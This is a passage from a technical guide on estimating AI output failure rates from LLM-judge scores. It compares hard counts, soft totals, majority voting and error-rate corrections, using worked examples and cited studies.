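After scoring every output, the evaluator has to turn 10,000 judgements into one failure rate. The two simplest methods are "classify and count" and "probabilistic classify and count", both described earlier. The first gives the hard count, which is the share of outputs flagged, and the second gives the soft total, which is the average score. In the running example, the judge flags 200 outputs at a threshold of 0.5, so the hard count is 2%. The scores add up to 9,000 × 0.02 + 800 × 0.30 + 200 × 0.90 = 600. Dividing by 10,000 gives a soft total of 6%, which is the true rate.

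The soft total is much more accurate here because the scores are assumed to be calibrated. With real judges the difference is smaller, and which method is better depends on the errors the judge makes.

### Misses and false alarms in the hard count

The hard count leaves out the failures that the judge misses and includes its false alarms:

outputs flagged = failures − misses + false alarms.

In the example, the hard count is 600 failures minus 420 misses plus 20 false alarms, which gives 200. The misses are the 180 failures with a score of 0.02 and the 240 with a score of 0.30. The hard count is right only when the numbers of misses and false alarms are equal.

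With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the expected hard count is θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp), and subtracting θ gives the bias:

bias = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se).

The first term is the share of outputs that are false alarms and the second is the share that are misses. For the judge in the example they are 0.2% and 4.2%, so the bias is −4 percentage points.

*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the formula with a classifier that looks for solar panels in satellite images. It correctly classifies 98% of the roofs with panels and 97% of the roofs without. In a town where 100 of 1,000 houses have panels, it counts 125, of which 98 are real and 27 are false alarms. In a city ten times larger, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000, which is still 25% too high. Judging more outputs wouldn't reduce the bias of the judge in the running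 example either. If the judge's errors are independent, they make the hard count vary by a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, but the bias is more than 30 times as large.

For any fixed sensitivity and specificity, Kloos and colleagues show that the hard count is unbiased at exactly one failure rate:

θ₀ = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)].

The solar-panel classifier gives the correct count only in a city where 60% of the roofs have panels, and the judge in the example, at a threshold of 0.5, does so only when 0.3% of outputs are failures.

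For single outputs, 0.5 is the best threshold for accuracy, because an output scored 0.30 is more likely to be harmless than not. But the hard count rounds every score to 0 or 1 before adding them up. Rounding lowers 9,000 of the scores by 0.02 each and 800 by 0.30 each, and raises 200 by 0.10 each. These changes are −180, −240 and +20, which lower the total by 400. When failures are rare, most scores lie below 0.5 and most of the rounding is downward, so the hard count from a calibrated judge is usually too low.

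### Choosing a threshold

The running example has only three different scores, so only four hard counts are possible. The last column gives θ₀, the only failure rate at which a judge with that sensitivity and specificity would count correctly.

| Threshold | Outputs flagged | False alarms | Misses | Hard count | θ₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
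| 0.2 | 1,000 | 580 | 180 | 10% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 420 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 more than doubles Youden's J, but it turns a four-point undercount into a four-point overcount. The uncorrected count is no closer to the truth, though the higher J helps an evaluator who then corrects the count using the judge's known error rates.

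With a labelled sample, an evaluator could instead look for the threshold at which the hard count matches the known failure rate. None of the four counts is 6%, but the evaluator could reach 6% by flagging the 200 outputs scored 0.90 and a random half of the 800 scored 0.30. (With finer scores, an ordinary threshold could do the same.) Like the earlier judge, this rule makes 300 misses and 300 false alarms, which cancel, so the count is exactly right. Its sensitivity is 0.50 and its specificity is 0.968.

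The match holds only at that failure rate. Suppose the evaluator applies the rule to other sets of outputs, where failures and non-failures each receive the same mix of scores as before but failures are more or less common:

| True failure rate | Hard count with the tuned rule |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 4.6% |
| 6% | 6.0% |
| 12% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 17.2% |

The hard count rises by only 0.47 points for every one-point rise in the true failure rate, which is the rule's J. If developers cut a model's failure rate from 6% to 1%, the hard count would fall only to 3.7%, showing less than half of the improvement. It could never fall below 3.2%, because the judge raises that many false alarms even when there are no failures. Because the threshold was tuned to the old failure rate, new estimates are biased towards that rate.

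### Calibration and the soft total

The soft total is right whenever the average score equals the failure rate. If w is the share of outputs in a score group, s is their score and f is the share of them that fail, then

bias = sum over groups of w × (s − f).

These are the same gaps that go into the expected calibration error (ECE), except that they keep their signs. Calibration guarantees an unbiased total because it makes every gap zero, but a total can also be unbiased without calibration if positive and negative gaps cancel. Suppose the outputs scored 0.02 fail 1% of the time, so they contain 90 failures instead of 180, and the 800 outputs scored 0.30 contain 330 failures instead of 240. Both scores are wrong, but there are still 600 failures, so the soft total is exactly right. It is also right for the judge that gives every output a score of 0.06 and can't tell failures from harmless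 replies. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good.

When the gaps all have the same sign, nothing cancels and the bias is as large as the ECE. The raw scores in the reliability table show this. They add up to 1,300 over the full 10,000 outputs, so the soft total is 13%, which is 7 points too high and matches the ECE of 0.070. A hard count of the same scores would have been closer, at 10% with a threshold of 0.5 and 5% with a threshold of 0.6. Adding up scores is a poor method if nobody has checked that they are calibrated.

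Platt scaling and isotonic regression both adjust the judge's probabilities so that they add up to the number of failures in the labelled sample. They do this even when the judge is poor, so a match on that sample doesn't show whether the judge is accurate.

Most of the excess in the raw total came from outputs that the judge rated as probably harmless. The 9,000 outputs with raw scores of 0.05 and 0.10 contributed 650 to the total although only 180 of them were failures, which accounts for 470 of the 700 surplus failures. These scores were only slightly too high on average, but the errors added up over so many outputs. The calibrated version of the judge can overestimate the failure rate in the same way. If the outputs scored 0.02 fail only 0.5% of the time, they contain 45 failures instead of 180. The true failure rate is then 465 in 10,000, or 4.65%, but the soft total is still 6% because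 the scores haven't changed.

That is an overestimate of 29%, from scores that are wrong by one and a half percentage points. For an error in either of the other groups to cause the same overestimate, the 800 outputs scored 0.30 would have to fail only 13% of the time, or the 200 outputs scored 0.90 only 22.5% of the time. A reviewer would notice the error in the top group after reading a handful of outputs. Errors in the bottom group are much harder to see. A random sample of 100 outputs contains about 90 from that group, and the chance of finding no failures among them is 16% if the true rate is 2% and 64% if it is 0.5%, so finding none does little to show which rate is right. In a sample of 1,000, the evaluator would expect 18 failures from that group at the higher rate and four or five at the lower one, which is usually enough to tell the rates apart.

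Reviews meant to check a soft total should prioritize low-scoring outputs, because the total depends most on them. Evaluators often send the highest-scoring outputs for review instead, because that is where the failures are. Small errors in low scores don't affect the hard count, but it leaves out every failure those scores represent. If there were 465 true failures, the hard count would still be 2%, further from the truth than the soft total's 6%.

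### A comparison in a working system

*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a commercial system that estimates how many of a customer's records match a criterion written in plain language. In one example, a hospital wants to know how many patients stopped taking a diabetes drug because their blood sugar stayed high. The system draws a random sample of up to 1,000 records, and a fast classifier scores each one. An isotonic table, fitted on past cases, converts each score into a probability. The system multiplies the average probability by the exact number of records, so its estimate is a soft total computed on a sample.

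The researchers knew the true count for 208 of these estimates, and worked out what other methods would have given in those cases. The errors are percentages of the true count.

| Method | Median error |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the calibrated probabilities | 29.6% |
| Hard count, threshold 0.1 | 157.5% |
| Hard count, threshold 0.35 | 21.6% |
| Hard count, threshold 0.9 | 88.3% |
| Hard count corrected for error rates | 52.5% |
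| Soft total corrected for error rates | 83.8% |

The best hard count beat the average. Its threshold of 0.35 was fitted on other customers' data, without using the answers it was tested against. The results at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 show how much worse the estimate would have been with a badly guessed threshold.

Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues kept the average anyway, because the hard count depended so heavily on the threshold and its intervals were less reliable. Intervals meant to contain the true count 90% of the time did so in 91.3% of cases around the average but only 88.9% around the hard count. When more than a fifth of the records matched, coverage around the hard count fell to 77.5%. The median error doesn't reflect such failures because it describes the typical query and ignores how large the worst errors are. The share of matching records ranged from under 1% to well over 20%,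 and a fixed threshold suits only one rate. A threshold tuned on queries that mostly had few matches would therefore be expected to give poor coverage at the high end. For an evaluator whose failure rates always fall in a narrow range, the tuned hard count might well be the better choice.

The corrected estimates did worst on rare criteria, where the average was more useful. Both corrected estimates were zero for every criterion that matched fewer than 1% of the records, because subtracting the expected false alarms can reduce an estimate to zero. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the average when matches were common. For true rates above 5%, they were within 8% of the truth in aggregate, while the average was 12% too high for rates between 5% and 20% and 8% too low for rates above 20%.

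In this study, the "true" count is the number of records that the company's own pipeline marks as matching, with a language-model judge making the final decision. The paper does not assess how well that judge agrees with people, so the comparison shows only how well a cheap classifier can predict a more expensive judge's totals. Both could be far from a human count.

Good calibration over a mixed collection of records did not guarantee accurate totals for single criteria. In a larger study, with 1.66 million scored records from hundreds of customers, the system's originally calibrated probabilities added up to 1.01 times the true number of matches overall. But they added up to 2.26 times the true number for criteria that matched fewer than 1% of the records, and 0.90 times for criteria that matched more than 20%.

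Fitting one calibration to several kinds of failure can cause the same problem. Suppose a judge looks for threats and false medical claims, and gives 400 outputs in each category a score of 0.30. If 10% of the suspected threats and 50% of the suspected false claims are real, then 30% of the 800 outputs are failures, so the score is calibrated over the two categories together. But the soft total is 120 failures in each category, when there are actually 40 threats and 200 false claims.

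Two opposite errors also cancelled in the figure of 1.01. The system assigned a probability of zero to the 83% of records that scored below 0.10. Only 0.42% of those records were matches, but that came to about 5,800, or 4% of all matches. Among the records scored 0.10 or higher, the probabilities were too high by about 0.02 to 0.04, which made up for the missing matches. These errors would not have cancelled in the same way for a criterion with a different mix of scores.

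Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues later refitted the calibration and tested it on customers it hadn't seen. The estimates still added up to 15% more than the true counts. Collecting more scores would not have helped much, because nearly all of the error came from the calibration rather than sampling. Using 500 records per estimate instead of 1,000 raised the median error only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

The estimates were too high for rare criteria and too low for common ones, a pattern that other researchers have also described. Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification*, describe both the hard count and the soft total as biased towards the class shares in the training data. When Moreo and Sebastiani varied the class shares widely in their 11 collections of tweets, the soft total had a larger average error than the hard count on every collection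 (0.132 against 0.110 overall). It had ranked best in the earlier study, where the shares hardly changed.

### Calibrating an average is not enough

Many judges give a grade instead of a probability of failure, and the evaluator counts the outputs below a pass mark. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested how well such counts match people's judgements. In a survey, workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The paper compared 33 combinations of judge and prompt with the workers on 4,501 ratings. When ratings below 7 were counted as failures, the workers' failure rate was 38.9%, while the judges' failure rates on the same responses ranged from 2.1% for Llama-3.3-70B to 97.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

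Most of the judges could tell better responses from worse ones to some degree, but a hard count also depends on where their scores fall relative to the pass mark. If a worker rates five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge ranks them in the same order as the worker but fails all five, while the worker fails only two.

Matching the workers' average rating didn't solve the problem either. The judge GPT-OSS-120B rated responses only 0.12 higher than the workers did on average, but its ratings gave a failure rate of 21.6%, about 17 points too low. Its ratings were less spread out than the workers' and bunched near the pass mark, so a small shift moved many responses across it.

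Lyu and Thompson then used isotonic regression to convert each judge's rating into the average rating that workers gave to responses the judge had rated the same. This reduced the bias in the average rating to at most 0.003 points for every judge with near-complete data. But when they counted converted ratings below 7 as failures, the failure rate was still wrong by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge. When they instead fitted the probability of passing and averaged those probabilities, the error was at most 0.1 percentage points.

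The choice of target matters because the failure rate depends on the spread of the ratings, which an average discards. Suppose a judge gives the same rating to 100 responses, and workers rate half of them 8 and half 5. The calibrated average is 6.5, which is below the pass mark, so the hard count is 100 failures when there are really 50. A calibrated probability of failure would be 0.50 for each response, and the soft total would be 50.

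The error of 0.1 points is less impressive than it looks, because the accuracy came from the labels rather than the judges. A constant fitted to the labelled responses, without using any judge, estimated the overall failure rate about equally well. The calibrated ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' individual ratings, so they were poor predictors of which responses a given worker would reject. The labelled and test responses were random parts of the same collection and had nearly the same failure rate. Under those conditions, it is hard to estimate the test rate more accurately than by reusing the labelled rate. Moreo and Sebastiani warn of the same problem in tests of quantification methods where the class shares barely change.

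The audit also compared three ways to choose a judge. In 1,000 random splits of the tasks, Lyu and Thompson picked the best judge by each criterion on one half and measured the error of its uncorrected hard count on the other. Picking the judge that ordered responses best gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points. Picking the judge with the most accurate hard count reduced this to 5.8 points, with only slightly worse ordering. Picking the judge with the smallest bias in its average rating always selected GPT-OSS-120B and gave 17.3 points. The researchers had already examined these judges on the same data, so the figures may not carry over to a new benchmark. Each response also had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement may reflect that worker's taste.

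### Averaging repeated verdicts or taking a majority vote

An evaluator who runs a yes-or-no judge several times on each output faces the same choice. They can average the share of "yes" answers over all outputs, which amounts to a soft total with the shares as scores. Or they can take a majority vote on each output and count the flagged outputs, which is a hard count with a threshold of one half.

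Royer-Carenzi and colleagues compared the bias of the two methods, again assuming independent errors, and also that each run is right more often than wrong. Take the earlier judge that flags 80% of failures and 10% of harmless outputs on each run, with a failure rate of 6%. With five runs, a majority flags a failure 94.2% of the time and a harmless output 0.9% of the time. The expected estimates are:

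| Runs per output | Average share of "yes" | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 14.2% | 6.0% |

More runs don't change the average, but they improve the majority vote because a harmless output would have to be wrongly flagged on most of its runs to count as a failure. An even number of runs is wasteful because, if ties count as half a failure, four runs have the same expected result as three.

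The average can be less biased than the majority vote. It has no bias at the failure rate where a single run's misses and false alarms cancel, which is one third for this judge. Royer-Carenzi and colleagues prove that the majority vote is no more biased than the average outside an interval around that rate, and that the interval's width shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. With five runs, the average is less biased only when the true failure rate is between about 30% and 39%, and the majority vote is much less biased when failures are rare.

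Their data on 50 dental patients, 29 of them infected, support the same conclusion. The test missed about 34% of infections and gave false alarms on about 19% of readings from healthy patients, which implies that roughly 46% of results were positive on average. The majority vote gives 52%, and the true share of infected patients was 58%. With so few patients, the difference may be partly due to chance.

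Rounding scores to 0 or 1 improves the estimate here, although it made the estimate worse in the running example. It helps here because the share of "yes" verdicts from a judge with independent errors isn't a calibrated probability. When two of five runs flag an output, the share is 0.40 but the chance of a failure is only 4.3%, so rounding down to 0 brings the score closer to the actual chance. A calibrated score of 0.30 is already right, and rounding it down to 0 drops real failures from the estimate.

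Which case applies depends on why the runs disagree. Suppose the judge in the running example flags each output with probability equal to its calibrated score, so that it flags an output scored 0.30 on about 30% of runs. The runs then differ because the outputs are ambiguous, and their errors aren't independent given whether an output actually failed. The average share of "yes" verdicts would be 6%, the correct failure rate. With many runs, the majority-vote estimate would approach 2%, because it would count every output scored 0.30 as passing and miss the 240 failures among them.

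Neither method corrects errors that repeat on every run. If a judge always misses the same 20% of failures and always flags the same 10% of harmless outputs, the average and the majority vote both give an estimated failure rate of 14.2%. Language models often repeat their mistakes, so a majority vote would usually help a real judge with these error rates less than it does in the table.

The evaluator can use a labelled sample to find out which case applies, by grouping the outputs by how many runs flagged them and measuring the share of failures in each group. If outputs flagged by two of five runs almost never fail, the majority vote gives the better estimate. If about 40% of them fail, the average does. With enough labels, the evaluator can convert each output's flag count into a calibrated probability and add up the probabilities instead of choosing between the two methods.

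## Correcting a rate with the judge's known error rates

An evaluator can also use a labelled sample to correct the hard count. The evaluator uses the labels to estimate what share of failures the judge flags and what share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake, then uses those two rates to calculate the number of failures from the number of flags. Rogan and Gladen set out this method for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they call the share of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. In machine learning, the same method is called "adjusted classify and count".

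### Solving for the failure rate

With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the expected hard count p is the share of outputs that are caught failures plus the share that are false alarms:

p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. In the running example, at a threshold of 0.5, the judge flags 2% of all outputs, 30% of failures and 0.21% of non-failures (20 of 9,400). The corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.0021) / (0.30 − 0.0021) = 0.0179 / 0.2979, or 6%, which matches the true failure rate.

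The same formula works at other failure rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 12% of outputs were failures, this judge would flag about 3.8% of outputs, and the formula would turn 3.8% back into 12%.

The bias of the uncorrected count is easier to see if the equation for p is rewritten as a weighted average:

p = J · θ + (1 − J) · θ₀,

where θ₀ is the one failure rate at which misses and false alarms cancel. The expected hard count therefore always lies between the true rate and θ₀, and a lower J moves it closer to θ₀. In the example θ₀ is 0.3% and J is 0.298, so the count ends up 70% of the way from 6% to 0.3%, at 2%. The judge that Lee and colleagues use as their example has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, which puts θ₀ at 25%. Its hard count is too high when fewer than 25% of outputs fail and too low when more do.

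The correction undoes this by multiplying the distance between the count and θ₀ by 1/J. In the example, 2% is 1.7 points above 0.3%. Multiplying that distance by 3.36 gives 5.7 points, and adding back the 0.3 gives 6%. The method's main weakness is that it multiplies any random error in the count by the same factor.

### Correcting a soft total

The soft total has an equivalent correction, which Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification*, set beside the hard one. The average score among failures takes the place of sensitivity, and the average score among non-failures takes the place of the false-alarm rate:

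θ = (soft total − average among non-failures) / (average among failures − average among non-failures).

In the running example, the average score is 0.396 among failures and 0.0386 among non-failures. Correcting the soft total of 0.06 gives (0.06 − 0.0386) / (0.396 − 0.0386), which is still 6% because the soft total was already right. If failures rose to 12% and each class kept the same mix of scores, the soft total would rise to only 8.1%, and the correction would bring it to 12%.

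This method works with any score whose average differs between failures and non-failures. The scores don't have to be well calibrated, though Esuli and colleagues treat calibration as essential. The raw scores in the reliability table average 0.13, which would give a failure rate of 13%. They average 0.5325 among failures and 0.1043 among non-failures, so the corrected rate is (0.13 − 0.1043) / (0.5325 − 0.1043), or 6%. Calibration does make the corrected estimate somewhat less noisy.

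To test the methods, Esuli and colleagues trained classifiers on English product reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in German, French and Japanese. For each language and product type, they drew 2,100 samples of 200 reviews, with true shares from 1% to 99%. They tried ten combinations of method and cross-language text representation, and the corrected soft total with one of the two representations had the lowest absolute error overall. But whether scores beat verdicts depends on the problem and on the quality of the probabilities, as Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*.

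### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labels. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 more outputs, drawn at random from the same population, and happen to find exactly the proportions in the table, so the judge flagged 18 of the 60 failures and 2 of the 940 non-failures. If it had flagged 15 of the failures instead, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.25 and the corrected rate 7.2%. If it had flagged 21, the corrected rate would be 5.1%.

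The delta method turns such shifts into a variance. It works out how much the estimate moves when one input moves slightly, squares that slope, multiplies it by the input's own variance, and adds up the results. A small rise in the flagged share raises the estimate by 1/J times as much. A small rise in sensitivity lowers it by θ/J times as much, and a small rise in specificity raises it by (1 − θ)/J times as much. With n judged outputs, m_F labelled failures and m_N labelled non-failures, the variance is approximately

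[p(1 − p)/n + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m_F + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m_N] / J².

The table shows the standard error that each term would produce by itself in the example.

| Source of uncertainty | Sample | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of outputs flagged | 10,000 judged outputs | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 60 labelled failures | 1.19 |
| Specificity | 940 labelled non-failures | 0.47 |
| All three together | | 1.37 |

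Judging more outputs would reduce only the first term. Even with a million of them, the standard error would be about 1.28 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 labelled failures.

If sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, only the first term remains, and it applies to the failure rate in the wider population. Kloos and colleagues give a smaller variance, with θ · Se(1 − Se) + (1 − θ) · Sp(1 − Sp) in place of p(1 − p), because they treat the number of failures in the set as fixed. Their variance gives a standard error of 0.41 points instead of 0.47 for the failure rate among these particular 10,000 outputs.

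Every term is divided by J², so halving J quadruples the variance if the other quantities stay the same. The factor 1/J² is 1.2 when J is 0.9, 11 when J is 0.3 and 100 when J is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore recommends reporting J with its own interval before trusting a corrected rate. In that paper, the model Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The judge's J was 0.094, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.247, which includes zero, where the formula has no solution.

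A higher J doesn't always make the estimate more precise, because the terms in the numerator can grow too. Lowering the threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.2 raises J from 0.298 to 0.638, which makes J² about 4.6 times as large. But the judge then flags 6.2% of non-failures, and the specificity term becomes 27 times as large. The standard error is 1.37 points at both thresholds. Correcting the soft total instead lowers the standard error to 1.08 points, because the scores separate the outputs into three groups, at 0.02, 0.30 and 0.90, while a yes-or-no verdict has to merge two of them.

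Kloos and colleagues describe several ways to choose a threshold when scores are finer than this. One picks the threshold where sensitivity is 0.50. Another, Median Sweep, computes a corrected rate at every threshold where J exceeds a quarter and takes their median. Their own method, Continuous Sweep, fits smooth curves to the error rates and takes the mean instead. These changes let them derive formulas for its bias and variance, and then find the range of thresholds that minimises the variance. In their simulations, Continuous Sweep generally did better than the other corrected counts.

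### Estimates below 0 or above 1

The corrected rate is between 0 and 1 only if the flagged share is between the judge's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity. The true values always meet this condition, but estimates of them may not. For example, if a judge flags 2% of the outputs and 3% of the labelled non-failures, the formula gives a negative failure rate.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives an example that comes close to this. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

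Although the test discriminates well (J = 0.91), about 80% of the variance comes from measuring specificity on only 32 people. One of them was a false positive. With none, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%. When a condition is uncommon, most people tested are healthy, so a small error in the false-positive rate can shift the estimate by more than the true prevalence.

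Evaluators usually clip a corrected rate that falls outside the range from 0 to 1, replacing a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. Damke and Hüllermeier prefer to search among valid rates for the one that best reproduces the observed verdicts, which gives the same answer as clipping when there are only two classes. Neither method adds information, so a clipped estimate of 0 doesn't mean that the model never fails. Clipping also biases the estimate upward when the true rate is near 0, because it raises negative estimates without lowering overestimates. An evaluator who averages corrected rates over many small sets should therefore average before clipping.

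An impossible estimate can also mean that the judge behaves differently on the new outputs than on the labelled ones. If the labelled sample is large and the estimate is still far below 0, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should label some of the new outputs before reporting anything.

The correction also works for judges that sort outputs into several grades. Instead of two error rates, it uses a table of how often the judge assigns each grade to outputs of each true grade. Treating this table as a matrix and multiplying the judge's grade shares by its inverse gives estimates of the true shares. If the judge can't tell two grades apart, the matrix has no inverse and the data can't determine how common each of them is.

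Lee and colleagues simulated this correction with 1,000 items in six grades, 200 labelled items and a judge that favoured the middle grades. The true number of "weak accept" items was 250. The judge assigned that grade to 312 items on average, and the correction reduced the average to 264. But the average corrected count for "weak reject" had a standard error of 11.8 over ten repetitions, which implies a standard deviation of about 37 items for single runs. The uncorrected count for that grade was only 22 too high, so a typical single run would have been closer to the true count without the correction.

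### When the correction increases the error

Correcting a rate removes most of its bias but adds variance. This is worthwhile in the running example, where the hard count barely varies but is 4 points too low, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.37 points. The corrected rate also has a small bias, because errors in the estimated J don't fully average out when we divide by it. By Lee and colleagues' approximation, this bias is about +0.2 points with 60 labelled failures.

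The trade is less favourable in some of their simulations. They used 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, half of them failures, with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. The formulas above give each method's typical error (the square root of the average squared error, which combines bias and variance) at different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Expected hard count | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
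| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% | 8.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 10% | 16% | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 22% | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 25% | 25% | 1.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 40% | 34% | 6.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 60% | 46% | 14.1 points | 5.6 points |

The uncorrected count is closer to the truth on average than the corrected one when the failure rate is between about 13% and 37%. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis in which Greiner reached the same general conclusion for medical tests, mathematically and in simulations.

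An evaluator can't easily take advantage of this, because it depends on the unknown failure rate. The uncorrected count also looks more precise than it is. At a true rate of 20%, an ordinary 95% interval around it would contain that rate only about two thirds of the time. Collecting more labels is usually the better response to a noisy correction.

Lee and colleagues also found the effect in real data. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, to rank six models by how often each won. They then measured how often an estimated ranking matched the human one exactly over 100 random splits. With 10% of the data labelled, the correction raised this rate from 0% to 37% for Gemini 3 Flash as judge and from 7% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It lowered the rate from 86% to 46% for GPT-4.1, whose raw verdicts already ranked the models well.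 With 40% labelled, it raised GPT-4.1's rate from 61% to 75%.

### An interval and a rule for choosing labels

A simple interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected rate works poorly with few labels. If the judge flagged none of the labelled non-failures, for example, the variance formula would treat its specificity as perfect and known for certain. Lee and colleagues adopt an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. The evaluator calculates it as follows:

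1. Add 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged outputs to the judged set.
2. Add one flagged and one unflagged output to the labelled failures, and do the same for the labelled non-failures.
3. Recalculate the corrected rate and its standard error from these adjusted numbers.
4. Shift the centre by 2 · 1.96² · [θ · Se(1 − Se)/m_F − (1 − θ) · Sp(1 − Sp)/m_N].
5. Extend the interval by 1.96 standard errors each way and cut it off at 0 and 1.

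In the running example, with 1,000 labels, the adjusted sensitivity is 19/62 and the adjusted specificity is 939/942. The interval runs from 3.2% to 8.3%, compared with 3.3% to 8.7% for the simple version.

Lee and colleagues simulated 21 failure rates, with 10,000 repetitions at each, and the adjusted interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. Intervals around the uncorrected count almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the rates tested. An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be informative. At a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 5 points, so the adjusted interval runs from roughly 0% to 20%.

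On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 10% of the data labelled, coverage for the six models was between 95% and 99%. If a lost comparison counts as a failure, the true failure rates ranged from 15% for GPT-4 to 79% for LLaMA-13B. The intervals' average widths were between 18 and 27 points. GPT-4 and Claude v1 differed by 6 points, far too little for intervals that wide to separate them. The coverage figures come from 100 splits of the same votes, so differences in coverage of a few points between models mean little.

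The width also depends on how many failures and non-failures the labelled sample contains. Translated into failure rates, Lee and colleagues' rule for the shortest interval is

m_F / m_N ≈ [p / (1 − p)] · √[(1 − Se) / (1 − Sp)].

The evaluator first labels a small pilot sample, such as ten failures and ten non-failures, to estimate rough error rates, and then uses the rule to split the remaining labels between failures and non-failures. In the paper's simulation, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split. In the running example, the ratio of failures to non-failures is 0.37, so 1,000 labels would cover 270 failures and 730 non-failures. The standard error would fall from 1.37 to 0.91 points. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both near 1. Sensitivity here is only 0.30, but the exact optimum would reduce the standard error only slightly further, to 0.89 points.

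The rule can be hard to follow because reviewers don't know which outputs are failures until they read them. At a failure rate of 6%, they would have to read about 4,500 random outputs to find 270 failures. The share of failures among those 4,500 would by itself estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, far smaller than the corrected count's standard error.

Searching only among flagged outputs would be quicker, but it would find only failures that the judge catches, so the estimated sensitivity would be 1 and the corrected rate about 1.8%. The rule is most useful when an evaluator already has a set of known failures, for instance from earlier audits, and has good reason to think that the judge detects them as often as new ones.

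### Whether the judge improves on the labels alone

An evaluator with a random labelled sample can ignore the judge and report the share of failures in the sample. In the running example, 1,000 labels give an estimate of 6% with a standard error of 0.75 points. The corrected hard count uses the same labels plus 10,000 verdicts, yet its standard error is 1.37 points. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and makes no use of the fact that 60 of the 1,000 labelled outputs failed.

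Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected count has the smaller variance. They assume a large random labelled sample and an unlimited number of judged outputs. Their condition is equivalent to a simple one, that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels must exceed 0.71. In the running example it is 0.51 at both thresholds. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition gives these ranges:

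| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rates at which the corrected count is better |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6.3% to 93.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% to 99.0% |

A judge that is right 95% of the time on both failures and non-failures therefore narrowly misses the requirement when 6% of outputs fail. The judge in Lee and colleagues' simulation, with rates of 0.70 and 0.90, doesn't meet it at any failure rate.

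They then checked seven real judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved the model Alpaca-13B. None met the condition at any failure rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. Using the human votes alone would have given a smaller variance in every case. Better judges might meet the condition, but the reference label here is one user's preference, and even a perfect judge of quality would disagree with some users.

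GPT-4.1 mini failed to meet the condition on Chatbot Arena, but it met the condition on AlpacaEval, another collection of paired answers with human preferences, when the task was to estimate how often GPT-4 won. An evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on each task.

When the labelled examples are a random sample of the outputs, there are better ways to combine the labels with the judge's verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that one of them, prediction-powered inference, has strictly smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. The correction is more useful when the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the outputs being evaluated. If reviewers deliberately labelled 100 failures and 100 non-failures, the 50% failure rate in that sample reflects only their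 choice. They can still use the sample to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and Lee and colleagues found that the corrected rate stayed unbiased as long as those two rates were the same in the labelled sample and the outputs being evaluated.

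## Correcting a rate with a random sample of human labels

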